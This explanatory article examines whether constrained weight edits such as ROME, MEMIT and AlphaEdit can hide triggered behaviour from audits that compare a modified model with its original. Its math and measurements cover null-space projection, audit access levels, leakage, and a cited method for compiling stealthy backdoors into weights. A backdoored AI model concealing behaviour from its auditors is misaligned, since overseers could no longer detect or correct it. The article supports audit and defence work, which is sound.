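# Can constrained weight edits hide behaviours from audits that compare models on ordinary inputs?

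## The question and what an auditor can see

A constrained edit changes the weights of a trained neural network to add a new behaviour while keeping its outputs the same or nearly the same on a chosen set of reference inputs. Researchers developed such edits to correct single facts in language models without disturbing everything else. These edits also make it harder to check a model that somebody else has changed. Suppose a company downloads a modified version of a well-known model and hires an auditor. The auditor asks the modified model and the original the same five thousand ordinary questions, and the answers match. The auditor still has to decide whether anything else about the model has changed.

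A comparison audit runs a suspect model and the original on the same ordinary inputs and looks for differences in their text, probabilities or internal numbers.

Modified models are common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading platform for sharing them, and found large family trees of models made by training earlier ones further. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads there, and models given a further round of general training accounted for another 16%. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such platforms do not verify whether an uploaded model results from the data and training its uploader describes. A modified model can also have a name very close to the original's.

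### Weights, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each recalculate them. The weights are the fixed numbers that govern those calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network, and training as repeatedly adjusting those strengths when the model makes mistakes. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 8 billion weights and 32 layers, and it represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

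The numbers that pass through a model as it processes a prompt are called activations. They depend on the prompt, while the weights stay the same. An auditor can therefore read the weights from the model's file but has to run the model to get its activations.

After the last layer, the model turns its final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. A standard formula then converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1 (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Given "The capital of France is", a model might put 0.92 on "Paris" and spread the rest over the other tokens. A second model that puts 0.70 on "Paris" outputs the same word whenever the software picks the most likely token, so an auditor who sees only text will miss the difference.

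Most weights are entries in matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each output number is the sum of one row's entries multiplied by the vector's matching entries. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns the vector (2, 5) into (15, 2), because the first row gives 0×2 + 3×5 = 15 and the second gives 1×2 + 0×5 = 2. In the Llama model above, a matrix that matters for later sections turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so it has nearly 59 million weights.

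The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, ranked by strength, each linking one input direction to one output direction. The small matrix has two parts. The stronger one multiplies the second input number by 3 and puts the result in the first output position. The weaker one multiplies the first input number by 1 and puts the result in the second output position. The strengths, 3 and 1, are the singular values. Without the weaker part, (2, 5) would become (15, 0) instead of (15, 2), so most of the output remains. In a real matrix each direction is a mixture of thousands of positions, but the decomposition works the same way.

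An auditor can apply the SVD to a model's own matrices or to the weight difference, which is the suspect model's weights minus the original's, matrix by matrix. Suppose somebody changes the 1 in the small matrix to 1.5. The weight difference is then zero except for one entry of 0.5, and the edited matrix turns (2, 5) into (15, 3). But both versions turn (0, 5) into (15, 0), and they agree on every other input whose first entry is zero. An auditor who tested only such inputs would see no difference. Constrained edits are designed to produce this kind of agreement in thousands of dimensions.

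### Fine-tuning, adapters and direct edits

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and it can change every weight. Youssef and colleagues compare what different methods need to change a single fact. They put full fine-tuning at thousands of examples or more and 100% of the weights.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones beside them. The most familiar kind, LoRA, places two thin matrices next to a large one and adds their product to it. For the 59-million-weight matrix above, a LoRA adapter made of sixteen simple parts, in the SVD sense, has about 295,000 weights, or 0.5% as many. Youssef and colleagues say that LoRA takes hundreds of examples and adds about 1% more weights over a whole model. An adapter is easy to notice when it arrives as a separate file, but its maker can add it into the original matrices before release,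 which gives the file the same form as any other model's.

In direct editing, the editor calculates a change to a few chosen matrices and writes it in, usually with no further training. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes the dominant approach as finding the weights most responsible for a given fact and adjusting them. ROME, an early method of this type, needs one example and changes one matrix, which Youssef and colleagues say contains no more than 1% of the weights. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass. MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights. The edited model has the same number of weights as before and runs at the same speed, so an auditor can't detect the edit from its size or response time.

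People edit models for ordinary reasons. Some facts go out of date, others were wrong from the start, and retraining a model from scratch to correct one of them is prohibitively expensive, as Suresh and Hariharan put it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a model that has to learn that Rishi Sunak has become British prime minister. After the edit, the model should give a new answer when asked who is married to the prime minister, because that answer follows from the new fact, but its answer about when Sunak was born should stay the same. People also edit models to remove sensitive data.

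Researchers score an edit on whether the model gives the new answer (efficacy), whether it still does so when the question is rephrased (generalization), and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same (specificity). On one standard set of questions, ROME scored 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalization in GPT2-XL, an older and fairly small model. ROME has no explicit safeguard for the other facts stored in the same matrix. AlphaEdit, the method that Suresh and Hariharan re-tested, adds a safeguard by constraining the edit.

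### Hidden behaviour and triggers

Hidden behaviour is behaviour that appears only under conditions that ordinary inputs rarely or never meet. The word, phrase or topic that switches it on is called the trigger. For example, a model might answer questions about cooking, tax and football just as it did before, and bring up whales only when the prompt contains the word "marzipan". An auditor who never used that word in a prompt would not see the behaviour. Security researchers call such a model backdoored, whatever the behaviour is. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a mild case in Gaperon, a 32-layer model with a trigger that affects which language it writes in.

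Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied models that answered questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The models normally gave the right city even when the user had suggested a wrong one, but they agreed with the user when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. A working trigger of this type succeeds on nearly every prompt that contains it, while accuracy on prompts without it remains unchanged at about 88%.

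Guessing the phrase is hopeless as a general strategy. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows close to six billion billion four-token sequences. At a thousand prompts a second, an auditor would need about 185 million years to try them all. The search is probably a little easier than that, since near variants of a trigger plausibly work too, as Khilar notes, but it is still hard enough that auditors look for a starting point other than blind search.

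Correcting a fact changes a model in much the same way as adding a hidden behaviour. After the Sunak edit, the model behaves differently on one topic, and an auditor who asks nothing about British politics will not notice. The two kinds of edit differ in what the editor intended and whether the editor told anyone, and an auditor cannot determine either from the weights.

### Four levels of access

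What an auditor can find depends first on what they have access to. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, from grey-box access to some internal information and white-box access to everything inside the model. They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code and training data. When a model has been modified, it also matters whether the auditor has a trusted original, a copy of the unedited model that they have good reason to believe is genuine. The paper's categories do not make this distinction, so the table divides access with it in mind.

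| What the auditor has | Audits it allows |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Behavioural probing, which means putting varied and unusual prompts to the suspect; a comparison audit of text, if the original is also open to questions, and of probabilities where the provider shows them |
| Weights, without a trusted original | All probing, plus study of the suspect's activations, further training of the suspect to draw out dormant behaviour, and spectral analysis (SVD) of its own matrices |
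| Weights, with a trusted original | All of the above, plus a full comparison audit that includes activations, subtraction of the weights, and spectral analysis of the weight difference |
| A verified record of how the model was made | A check of whether the model under audit is the one the record describes, and of which changes its makers applied |

Even the first level covers a range of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, order access to a language model from reply text to word probabilities and then to the hidden layers, starting with those nearest the output. An auditor who sees only reply text may not even know which model is answering. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), providers sometimes swap in a weaker or compressed model under heavy load without telling the evaluators, who have limited means of noticing.

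An auditor can learn about an edit without having the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports a method that uses only the edited weights to infer, with high accuracy, what an edit inserted, and a related method that distinguishes edited from unedited weights. These results concern edits that replace one object in a fact with another, so the auditor benefits from knowing what kind of change to look for.

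An auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's, but only if it is the right original. Hugging Face's records of which model was derived from which rely on what uploaders declare, and several people may have modified a model in turn. If the auditor subtracts the grandparent instead of the parent, the weight difference combines the changes made at both steps. Some methods need more models. In Khilar's method, the auditor has the suspect model, the original and about five benign fine-tunes of the original, which show what normal changes look like.

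An auditor might have a sound record, such as signed files and training logs, without ever seeing the weights, so the last row of the table is not simply a higher level of access. The word "verified" matters in that row because a description that only the model's maker can vouch for leaves the auditor trusting the party under audit.

For openly released models, anyone can reach the second level, and often the third, by downloading files. For closed models, outside evaluators mostly get black-box access through a provider's interface, and they rarely if ever see the inside of the model or its training data, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. They also get little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the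 EU's code of practice suggests 20 working days for most evaluations. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and, Goyal and colleagues report, could not query the main model involved.

There is some evidence on how much the extra access helps. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers, it was decisive for catching a developer who passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, the first step into the hidden layers brought the crucial gain, and going deeper added little. Neither task is a search for an edit. An earlier auditing game that they cite comes closer. In that game, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only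 query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much each helped.

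## How constrained edits preserve behaviour on reference inputs

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and the feed-forward block then processes each vector separately. Constrained edits usually change one matrix in the feed-forward block, and are based on the idea that this matrix stores facts.

### A matrix as a store of keys and values

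In the smallest Llama 3, the feed-forward block expands a token's vector to 14,336 numbers and applies a nonlinear function to them. The 59-million-weight matrix from the previous section, here called W, maps these back to 4,096 numbers, and the model adds the result to the token's vector. The vector k that enters W is the token's key, and the vector v = Wk that comes out is its value.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ROME method and treated a weight matrix W as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972. One matrix can store many pairs of keys and values. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of a matrix V, then WK is approximately V.

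"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested where GPT2-XL recalls facts, using 1,000 examples. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs over a run of neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts as the model reads the end of a name. Some facts don't fit this pattern, such as the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, where the decisive word was "Mitsubishi" rather than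 the end of the name.

To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, an editor needs a key vector that represents the Space Needle and a value vector that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME gets the key by running the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the vectors that enter W. It gets the value by gradient descent, adjusting W's output vector until "Paris" becomes the likely answer. The editor then has to change W so that it maps the key to the new value.

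### Balancing new facts against old ones

Many changes to W would do that, and most would disturb other facts. ROME looks for the change Δ that makes the new fact exact while moving the other values as little as possible:

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ subject to (W + Δ)k\* = v\*

Here k\* is the new key, v\* is the new value, and the bars measure the total size of the errors. The solution is

Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

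The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying Δ by k\* gives exactly v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the new value and the old one. Because Δ is one column times one row, its SVD has only one nonzero singular value. The matrix C records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the heavily used directions, so the edit acts mostly along directions that ordinary text uses little.

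ROME therefore gives other facts some protection. Suresh and Hariharan see no explicit safeguard in the method, and they write its formula without C. The protection is only partial because the edit must reproduce the new fact exactly, and the other values change as much as that requires.

Edits of this kind can affect much more than the edited sentence. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included "the stunning Loch Lomond".

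MEMIT drops the requirement that any one fact be exact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the new facts and the old ones into one sum:

minimise ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ and V₀ hold the old ones. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gaps that the edit has to close, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

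C₀ has the same role as C but is multiplied by a weight that the editor chooses, typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves the old facts better but fits the new ones less well. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, where ROME requires the new fact to satisfy an equation exactly and MEMIT minimises a least-squares error instead.

The change made it practical to edit many facts at once. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model got 96.7% of the new answers right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME to one fact after another, the model got 21.0% of the new answers right, which was worse than the unedited model, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

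Because MEMIT minimises the sum of errors on new and old facts, it can still accept larger errors on old facts to fit new ones more accurately. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that editing methods have in practice favoured the new facts and controlled the rest too little. Their method protects the old facts with a constraint instead of including their errors in the sum.

### AlphaEdit step by step

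The editor first collects reference keys, the keys that the model produces on inputs where its behaviour should stay the same. Fang and colleagues describe these inputs as 100,000 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia, and they cite MEMIT for the practice. In the appendix to the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues describe the sample differently. They ran whole Wikipedia articles through the model and saved the key for every token until they had 100,000. A list of facts and a sample of running text cover different parts of a model's behaviour, so an auditor would need to know which one the editor used.

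The reference keys, placed side by side, form the columns of the matrix K₀. For the Llama model, K₀ has 14,336 rows and 100,000 columns, or about 1.4 billion numbers. The editor multiplies K₀ by its transpose to get K₀K₀ᵀ, a 14,336 × 14,336 matrix about one-seventh the size.

The SVD of K₀K₀ᵀ gives 14,336 directions at right angles to each other, called eigenvectors, each with a strength called an eigenvalue. For a direction u of length 1, the eigenvalue is

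uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = (u·k₁)² + (u·k₂)² + … + (u·k₁₀₀₀₀₀)²

Each term is the square of one reference key's component along u. A sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero, so an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which no reference key has any component. These directions span the null space. The same argument shows that K₀ and K₀K₀ᵀ have the same null space, so the editor can work with K₀K₀ᵀ, the smaller matrix, without losing anything.

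In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 or less. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that the exact null space usually contains no directions, and that AlphaEdit's approximate version lets edits affect the reference inputs. The algebra that follows holds for an exact null space.

The editor puts the directions that survive the cut-off into the columns of a matrix Û and builds the projector:

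P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a vector by P keeps its components along those directions and removes everything else. A reference key has no such components, so P turns it into zero, and PK₀ = 0. If the editor adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ, the projector acts on each key before Δ does. Whatever Δ is, ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀ = V₀

The edited matrix maps every reference key to the same value as the original did, however large the edit. The same is true of any weighted sum of reference keys, because ΔP maps each term of the sum to zero.

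The editor now needs to find the best Δ for the new facts. The term for old facts is gone, and AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The term ‖ΔP‖² keeps the edit small and the calculation stable. Kₚ holds the keys of facts that the same editor inserted earlier, so the last term discourages the new edit from overwriting them. These earlier edits get only the soft protection that MEMIT gives, because the projector covers only K₀.

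Setting the derivative to zero gives the closed-form solution, a formula that yields the edit in one calculation:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. MEMIT's formula for repeated edits has K₀K₀ᵀ inside the brackets and no P. Fang and colleagues say the change takes a single line of code. The projector P depends only on the reference keys, so an editor can calculate it once and reuse it for any later edit.

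For a single new fact with no earlier edits, the formula simplifies to

ΔP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

where k is the new key and r is the gap between its new value and its old one. The edit depends on k only through Pk, the part of the new key that lies outside the reference directions. Without the penalty on the edit's size, the 1 in the denominator disappears and the new fact comes out exact.

### An example with three numbers

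Suppose keys have three entries, values have one, and W = (2, 1, 0). The reference keys are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), which all have zero as their third entry. W gives them the values 2, 1 and 8. The null space is the third direction, so the projector sets the first two entries of any key to zero.

The key (1, 0, 1) gives 2, and the editor wants it to give 5. The gap is 3, and the projected key is (0, 0, 1). Without the size penalty, the edit is (0, 0, 3) and the new matrix is (2, 1, 3). That key then gives 2 + 3 = 5, and the reference keys still give 2, 1 and 8. With the size penalty, the edit would be only (0, 0, 1.5), and the key would give 3.5. The penalty has less effect when the projected key is long.

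The input (1, 0, 0.1) is not one of the listed reference inputs, and the edit changes its output from 2 to 2.3. The shift of 0.3 is three times the input's third entry and does not depend on the other entries, so being close to the reference key (1, 0, 0) does not keep the output unchanged.

The constraint requires large edits for new facts whose keys resemble the reference keys, and these edits have larger side effects on inputs outside the reference set. In the example, if the output for the key (1, 0, 0.1) had to rise by 3, the edit would have to be (0, 0, 30), ten times as large as before, and the output for the unlisted key (1, 0, 1) would shift by 30. No edit under the constraint could change a fact with the key (1, 0, 0), because the projector turns that key into zero.

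MEMIT would also produce (0, 0, 3) here, because that edit fits the new fact and leaves the reference values unchanged, making both terms of MEMIT's sum zero. The two methods give different results when the new key lies wholly within the reference directions, as (1, 0, 0) does. AlphaEdit then cannot change the fact, while MEMIT changes it partially and alters some reference values. The results also differ when the reference keys have at least a small component in every direction, as Liu and colleagues say they usually do in real models.

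Suppose the editor adds (1, 0, 0.1) to the reference keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). No direction is completely empty any more, but the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.005, below the cut-off of 0.01, so AlphaEdit still treats that direction as free. The edit becomes roughly (−0.16, 0, 3.16). The new key still gives 5. The value for (1, 0, 0.1) rises by about 0.16, roughly half its earlier shift, but the value for (1, 0, 0), which did not change before, now falls by about 0.16. These shifts are leakage, the unintended change in a layer's outputs on reference inputs.

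### From one matrix to the whole network

AlphaEdit changes five matrices in the Llama model, in layers 4 to 8, but the model's answer also depends on all the layers above them. We can show by induction, one layer at a time, when the guarantee holds for the answer.

The original and edited models give the same next-token probabilities for a prompt if, when the original model processes it, the key at every token position in every edited layer is a reference key for that layer or a weighted sum of that layer's reference keys. Both models turn the prompt's tokens into the same vectors, so the first layer receives the same input in each. When a layer receives the same input in both models, its keys are also the same, because the edit doesn't change the attention weights or the earlier part of the feed-forward block. If the layer's W is unedited, equal keys give equal values. If it is edited,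 the change adds ΔPk, which is zero for these keys, so the values are still equal. The next layer therefore receives the same input in both models, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the last.

On such a prompt, a comparison audit would find no difference between the two models, including in their activations, even if its measurements were perfect.

The condition about every token position is demanding because attention carries information from each token to later ones. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the answer forms at "of" but depends on what the model computed at "Needle". If the editor collected keys only at the last token of each subject's name, the guarantee would not cover the positions after "Needle". The edit could change the vectors there, and attention in higher layers could pass the change on to later positions. Positions before the first change would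 stay the same, because attention does not carry information backward.

Saving the key for every token extends the guarantee to more positions, but still only to the sampled ones. A word's key depends on the text before it, which is why ROME averages it over several openings. Preserving the model's behaviour on "Needle" in one article therefore doesn't guarantee the same for "Needle" in another. The exact guarantee applies to a new sentence only if its keys are weighted sums of sampled keys. Even for a covered prompt, it applies to the next-token probabilities but not the whole reply, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suresh and Hariharan call the guarantee local to the snapshot of keys from which the editor built the projector.

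The argument also requires the null space to be exact at each edited layer. Suppose the edit in layer 4 slightly changes that layer's output on a reference input. The key that enters W in layer 5 then differs slightly from the one the editor sampled, and layer 5's projector may not map the new key to zero, even if it was exact for the old keys. Meng and colleagues deal with a related effect in MEMIT. Changing one layer alters the activations above it, so they edit in ascending order and recalculate the activations after each change. This helps to fit the new facts but does not restore the activations on reference inputs to their old values.

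### Origins in continual learning

Fang and colleagues took their projection from continual learning, the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing what it learned earlier. Ordinary training on a new task often ruins performance on old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, explain the connection with inputs. Training changes a matrix in the direction of the gradient, and for a single example the gradient is the error times the input to that matrix:

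gradient = δxᵀ

Here δ is the error and x is the input. Each training step therefore changes how the matrix transforms the directions spanned by the new task's inputs. Old inputs with components in those directions then produce different outputs, which causes forgetting.

Gradient Projection Memory stores the main directions of layer inputs from earlier tasks. After each task, it runs a sample of examples through the network, collects the inputs to every layer and applies the SVD. It keeps enough of the strongest directions to account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared size, such as 95% or 99%. During later tasks, it subtracts from each gradient the part that lies along the stored directions. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) uses the same rule to train one network on data from many separate users. It stores only these directions,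 so it doesn't need to keep the training examples.

Adam-NSCL, the method that Fang and colleagues cite for their projector, instead keeps the directions in which old inputs have no component (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*). *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) describes how the trainer computes the same kind of matrix as K₀K₀ᵀ from past inputs, builds P from the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, and multiplies each gradient by P. AlphaEdit uses this projector in a single calculation instead of thousands of training steps.

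Each method needs a rule for deciding which directions count as empty. According to *LibContinual* (2025), Adam-NSCL counts a direction as empty if its singular value is no more than a chosen multiple of the smallest one. AlphaEdit uses a fixed cut-off for eigenvalues, so which directions count as empty depends on the scale of the keys. If the keys were ten times as long, the eigenvalues would be a hundred times as large, and fewer directions would count as empty.

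Saha and colleagues tested the effect of their threshold, which sets the share of old inputs that the stored directions must cover. They measured ΔWx, the change in a layer's output on old inputs, which they call interference activation. In an edited model, this corresponds to leakage. Raising the threshold reduced the leakage and made the network forget less, but it left fewer directions for new tasks. After five unrelated image datasets, 78% of the available space was closed to further updates.

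#### Protecting outputs instead of inputs

Orthogonal Gradient Descent instead protects the network's final output on old examples. For each example, it calculates the gradient of the output, which lists how the output would respond to a small change in each weight and points in the direction in which the output changes fastest. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) proposes keeping each new update at right angles to all the stored gradients. A task with 1,000 examples and ten classes would require 10,000 gradients, one per class for each example. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) studies a version that saves memory by storing only the gradient for the correct class, which leaves the scores for the other classes without direct protection.

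An update at right angles to the gradient preserves the output only to first order. If f is the output, w the weights and d the update, then

f(w + d) = f(w) + ∇f·d + terms in d² and higher

The constraint makes ∇f·d zero and does nothing about the remaining terms. They are tiny for a tiny update and grow quickly after that.

A network with two weights in a row is enough to show this. It multiplies an input x by a and then by b. With a = 2, b = 1 and x = 1, the output is 2. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (1, 2), so an update of (2t, −t) is at right angles to it for any t. After the update, the output is

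(2 + 2t)(1 − t) = 2 − 2t²

The output falls to 1.98 with t = 0.1 and to 0 with t = 1. The second update is ten times as large as the first and its error is a hundred times as large, although both satisfy the constraint exactly.

Projection against stored inputs has no such limit on size, since ΔPk = 0 still holds as Δ grows, but it allows fewer kinds of edits. In the two-weight network, the stored input already covers the only input direction, so the projection would allow no change at all. Orthogonal Gradient Descent allows a and b to change together because it protects the final output and lets the network's intermediate values change.

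That freedom lets activations change more than the output does. With t = 0.1, the number between the two weights rises by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, while the output changes by 1%. An audit that also compares activations could detect this change on the reference inputs. An exact input-based projection causes no such change, because it fixes each layer's output on those inputs.

Saha and colleagues compared an input-based projection method, Gradient Projection Memory, with Orthogonal Gradient Descent on a series of ten tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits. Gradient Projection Memory reached an average accuracy of 93.91%, against 82.56% for Orthogonal Gradient Descent, and needed about 400 times less memory. Orthogonal Gradient Descent also assumes small steps, which Saha and colleagues say limits how well it scales to long series of tasks on complex data.

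Both approaches have trouble when old and new inputs overlap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that orthogonal projection confines each new task to a smaller space than the last and can fail when tasks share much of their input space. In factual editing, such overlap makes Pk short, so the edit has to be large.

*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the need for stored inputs by applying the SVD to the current weights W and confining new learning to the directions with the smallest singular values. Without reference keys, however, the method can't guarantee that outputs on old inputs stay the same. Old inputs may still have components along those directions, and changing W there would alter their outputs.

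The equations are the same whatever the new key and value represent. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* that an edit under a null-space constraint can add behaviour that appears only with a trigger, while leaving behaviour on prompts without the trigger largely unchanged.

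## How far the preservation holds when edited models are measured

AlphaEdit's guarantee depends on a usable exact null space, which real models usually lack, so in practice its edits leak.

### Why every edit leaks

Each reference key that isn't a weighted sum of the earlier ones reduces the null space of K₀K₀ᵀ by one dimension. In Llama 3 8B, after 14,336 such keys, the null space contains only the zero vector. An exact projector would then turn every new key into zero, and the editor could not change anything.

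Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, did the same count for MEMIT, which has the opposite requirement. MEMIT's formula inverts a matrix built from the reference keys and the new keys, which is possible only if those keys together span every direction. That takes at least 6,400 independent keys for GPT2-XL, and MEMIT's developers used about 44 million tokens. Keys from ordinary text overlap, so the minimum number is not always enough. With that minimum, the matrix sometimes could not be inverted in Llama 2 7B. AlphaEdit's sample of 100,000 keys is about seven times the minimum for Llama 3 8B, and Liu and colleagues describe K₀K₀ᵀ as typically full rank.

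AlphaEdit therefore relies on its cut-off for small eigenvalues, which is 0.01 according to Fang and colleagues and 0.02 according to Liu and colleagues. With either value PK₀ is not exactly zero, so each edit leaks a little. Liu and colleagues measure the leakage as

leakage = ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

Here Δ is the final edit, including the projector, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Since WK₀ = V₀, the leakage is ‖ΔK₀‖.

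The cut-off does put a ceiling on it. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the directions that survive the cut-off, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

leakage² = λ₁‖Δu₁‖² + λ₂‖Δu₂‖² + … ≤ cut-off × ‖Δ‖²

The leakage is thus at most 10% of the edit's size with a cut-off of 0.01, and at most about 14% with a cut-off of 0.02. In the three-number example, the leaky edit had a size of about 3.16 and moved two reference values by 0.16 each, so the leakage was 0.22, below the bound of 0.32. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) gives a similar bound, which also grows in proportion to the edit's size.

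Liu and colleagues tracked the leakage of AlphaEdit's accumulated change over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. The leakage kept growing and was often higher than MEMIT's. This can happen because AlphaEdit dropped MEMIT's penalty on changes to the reference outputs. The penalty would be unnecessary if the null space were exact, but it is approximate, so AlphaEdit can change weights along directions with eigenvalues just under the cut-off as freely as along directions with eigenvalues of zero.

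Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty. They tested it on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for a model to adopt. After 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave 89.0% of the new answers with the penalty and none without it. But Llama also collapsed when they kept the penalty and left earlier edits out of the projector, and GPT-J stayed above 95% without either safeguard. Leakage is probably one of several causes of the damage.

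### How much the projector contributes

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined the projector that AlphaEdit computes for Llama 3 8B. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the cut-off. The projector removes those and keeps the rest, so it is close to the identity matrix, and the approximate null space covers nearly the whole space.

When they then switched the projector off but kept the penalty on the edit's size, efficacy, generalization and specificity hardly changed over most of the range of penalties they tried. Weakening the penalty had a much larger effect. At the lowest setting, the edits grew by many orders of magnitude and performance collapsed. Lowering the cut-off, so that the projector removed more directions, improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization, evidently because the extra directions carried information needed for the new facts.

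Fang and colleagues credit the projection for AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT, but AlphaEdit also adds a size penalty, so their comparison of the two methods cannot show which is responsible. Yang and colleagues test the projector and the penalty separately, although they score answers to test questions and do not measure leakage. The projector removes a few dozen directions that reference keys use most, so it may still reduce leakage noticeably. If Yang and colleagues are otherwise right, a constrained edit preserves other behaviour mainly by being small, so a large edit could satisfy the constraint and still do damage.

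The protection also depends on which reference inputs are chosen. *Moir* (2026) argues that keys from a narrow body of factual text cover only the directions involved in recalling facts, so edits can still change the directions that specialised subjects depend on. In its tests on an OLMo 2 model, knowledge of different fields degraded at different rates as the edits accumulated.

Later processing can also break the constraint. Sugawara and Okada used a merging rule designed for MEMIT to combine AlphaEdit changes from several parties, 5,000 edits in total. Each party's own change satisfied the constraint almost perfectly, but up to 14% of the merged change, by size, fell outside the approximate null space. Edit success in GPT2-XL was 17 percentage points lower than when one editor made all the edits. Their own rule, which matches the merge to AlphaEdit's formula, removed the part of the change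 outside the approximate null space.

### Re-testing AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan ran the released AlphaEdit code on the three models from the original paper. They inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into each model in batches of 100, and their scores were close to the published ones.

| Model | Efficacy, original | Efficacy, re-test | Specificity before editing | Specificity after, original | Specificity after, re-test |
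|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 99.3% | 89.5% | 67.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.1% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 99.8% | 83.4% | 75.5% | 75.7% |

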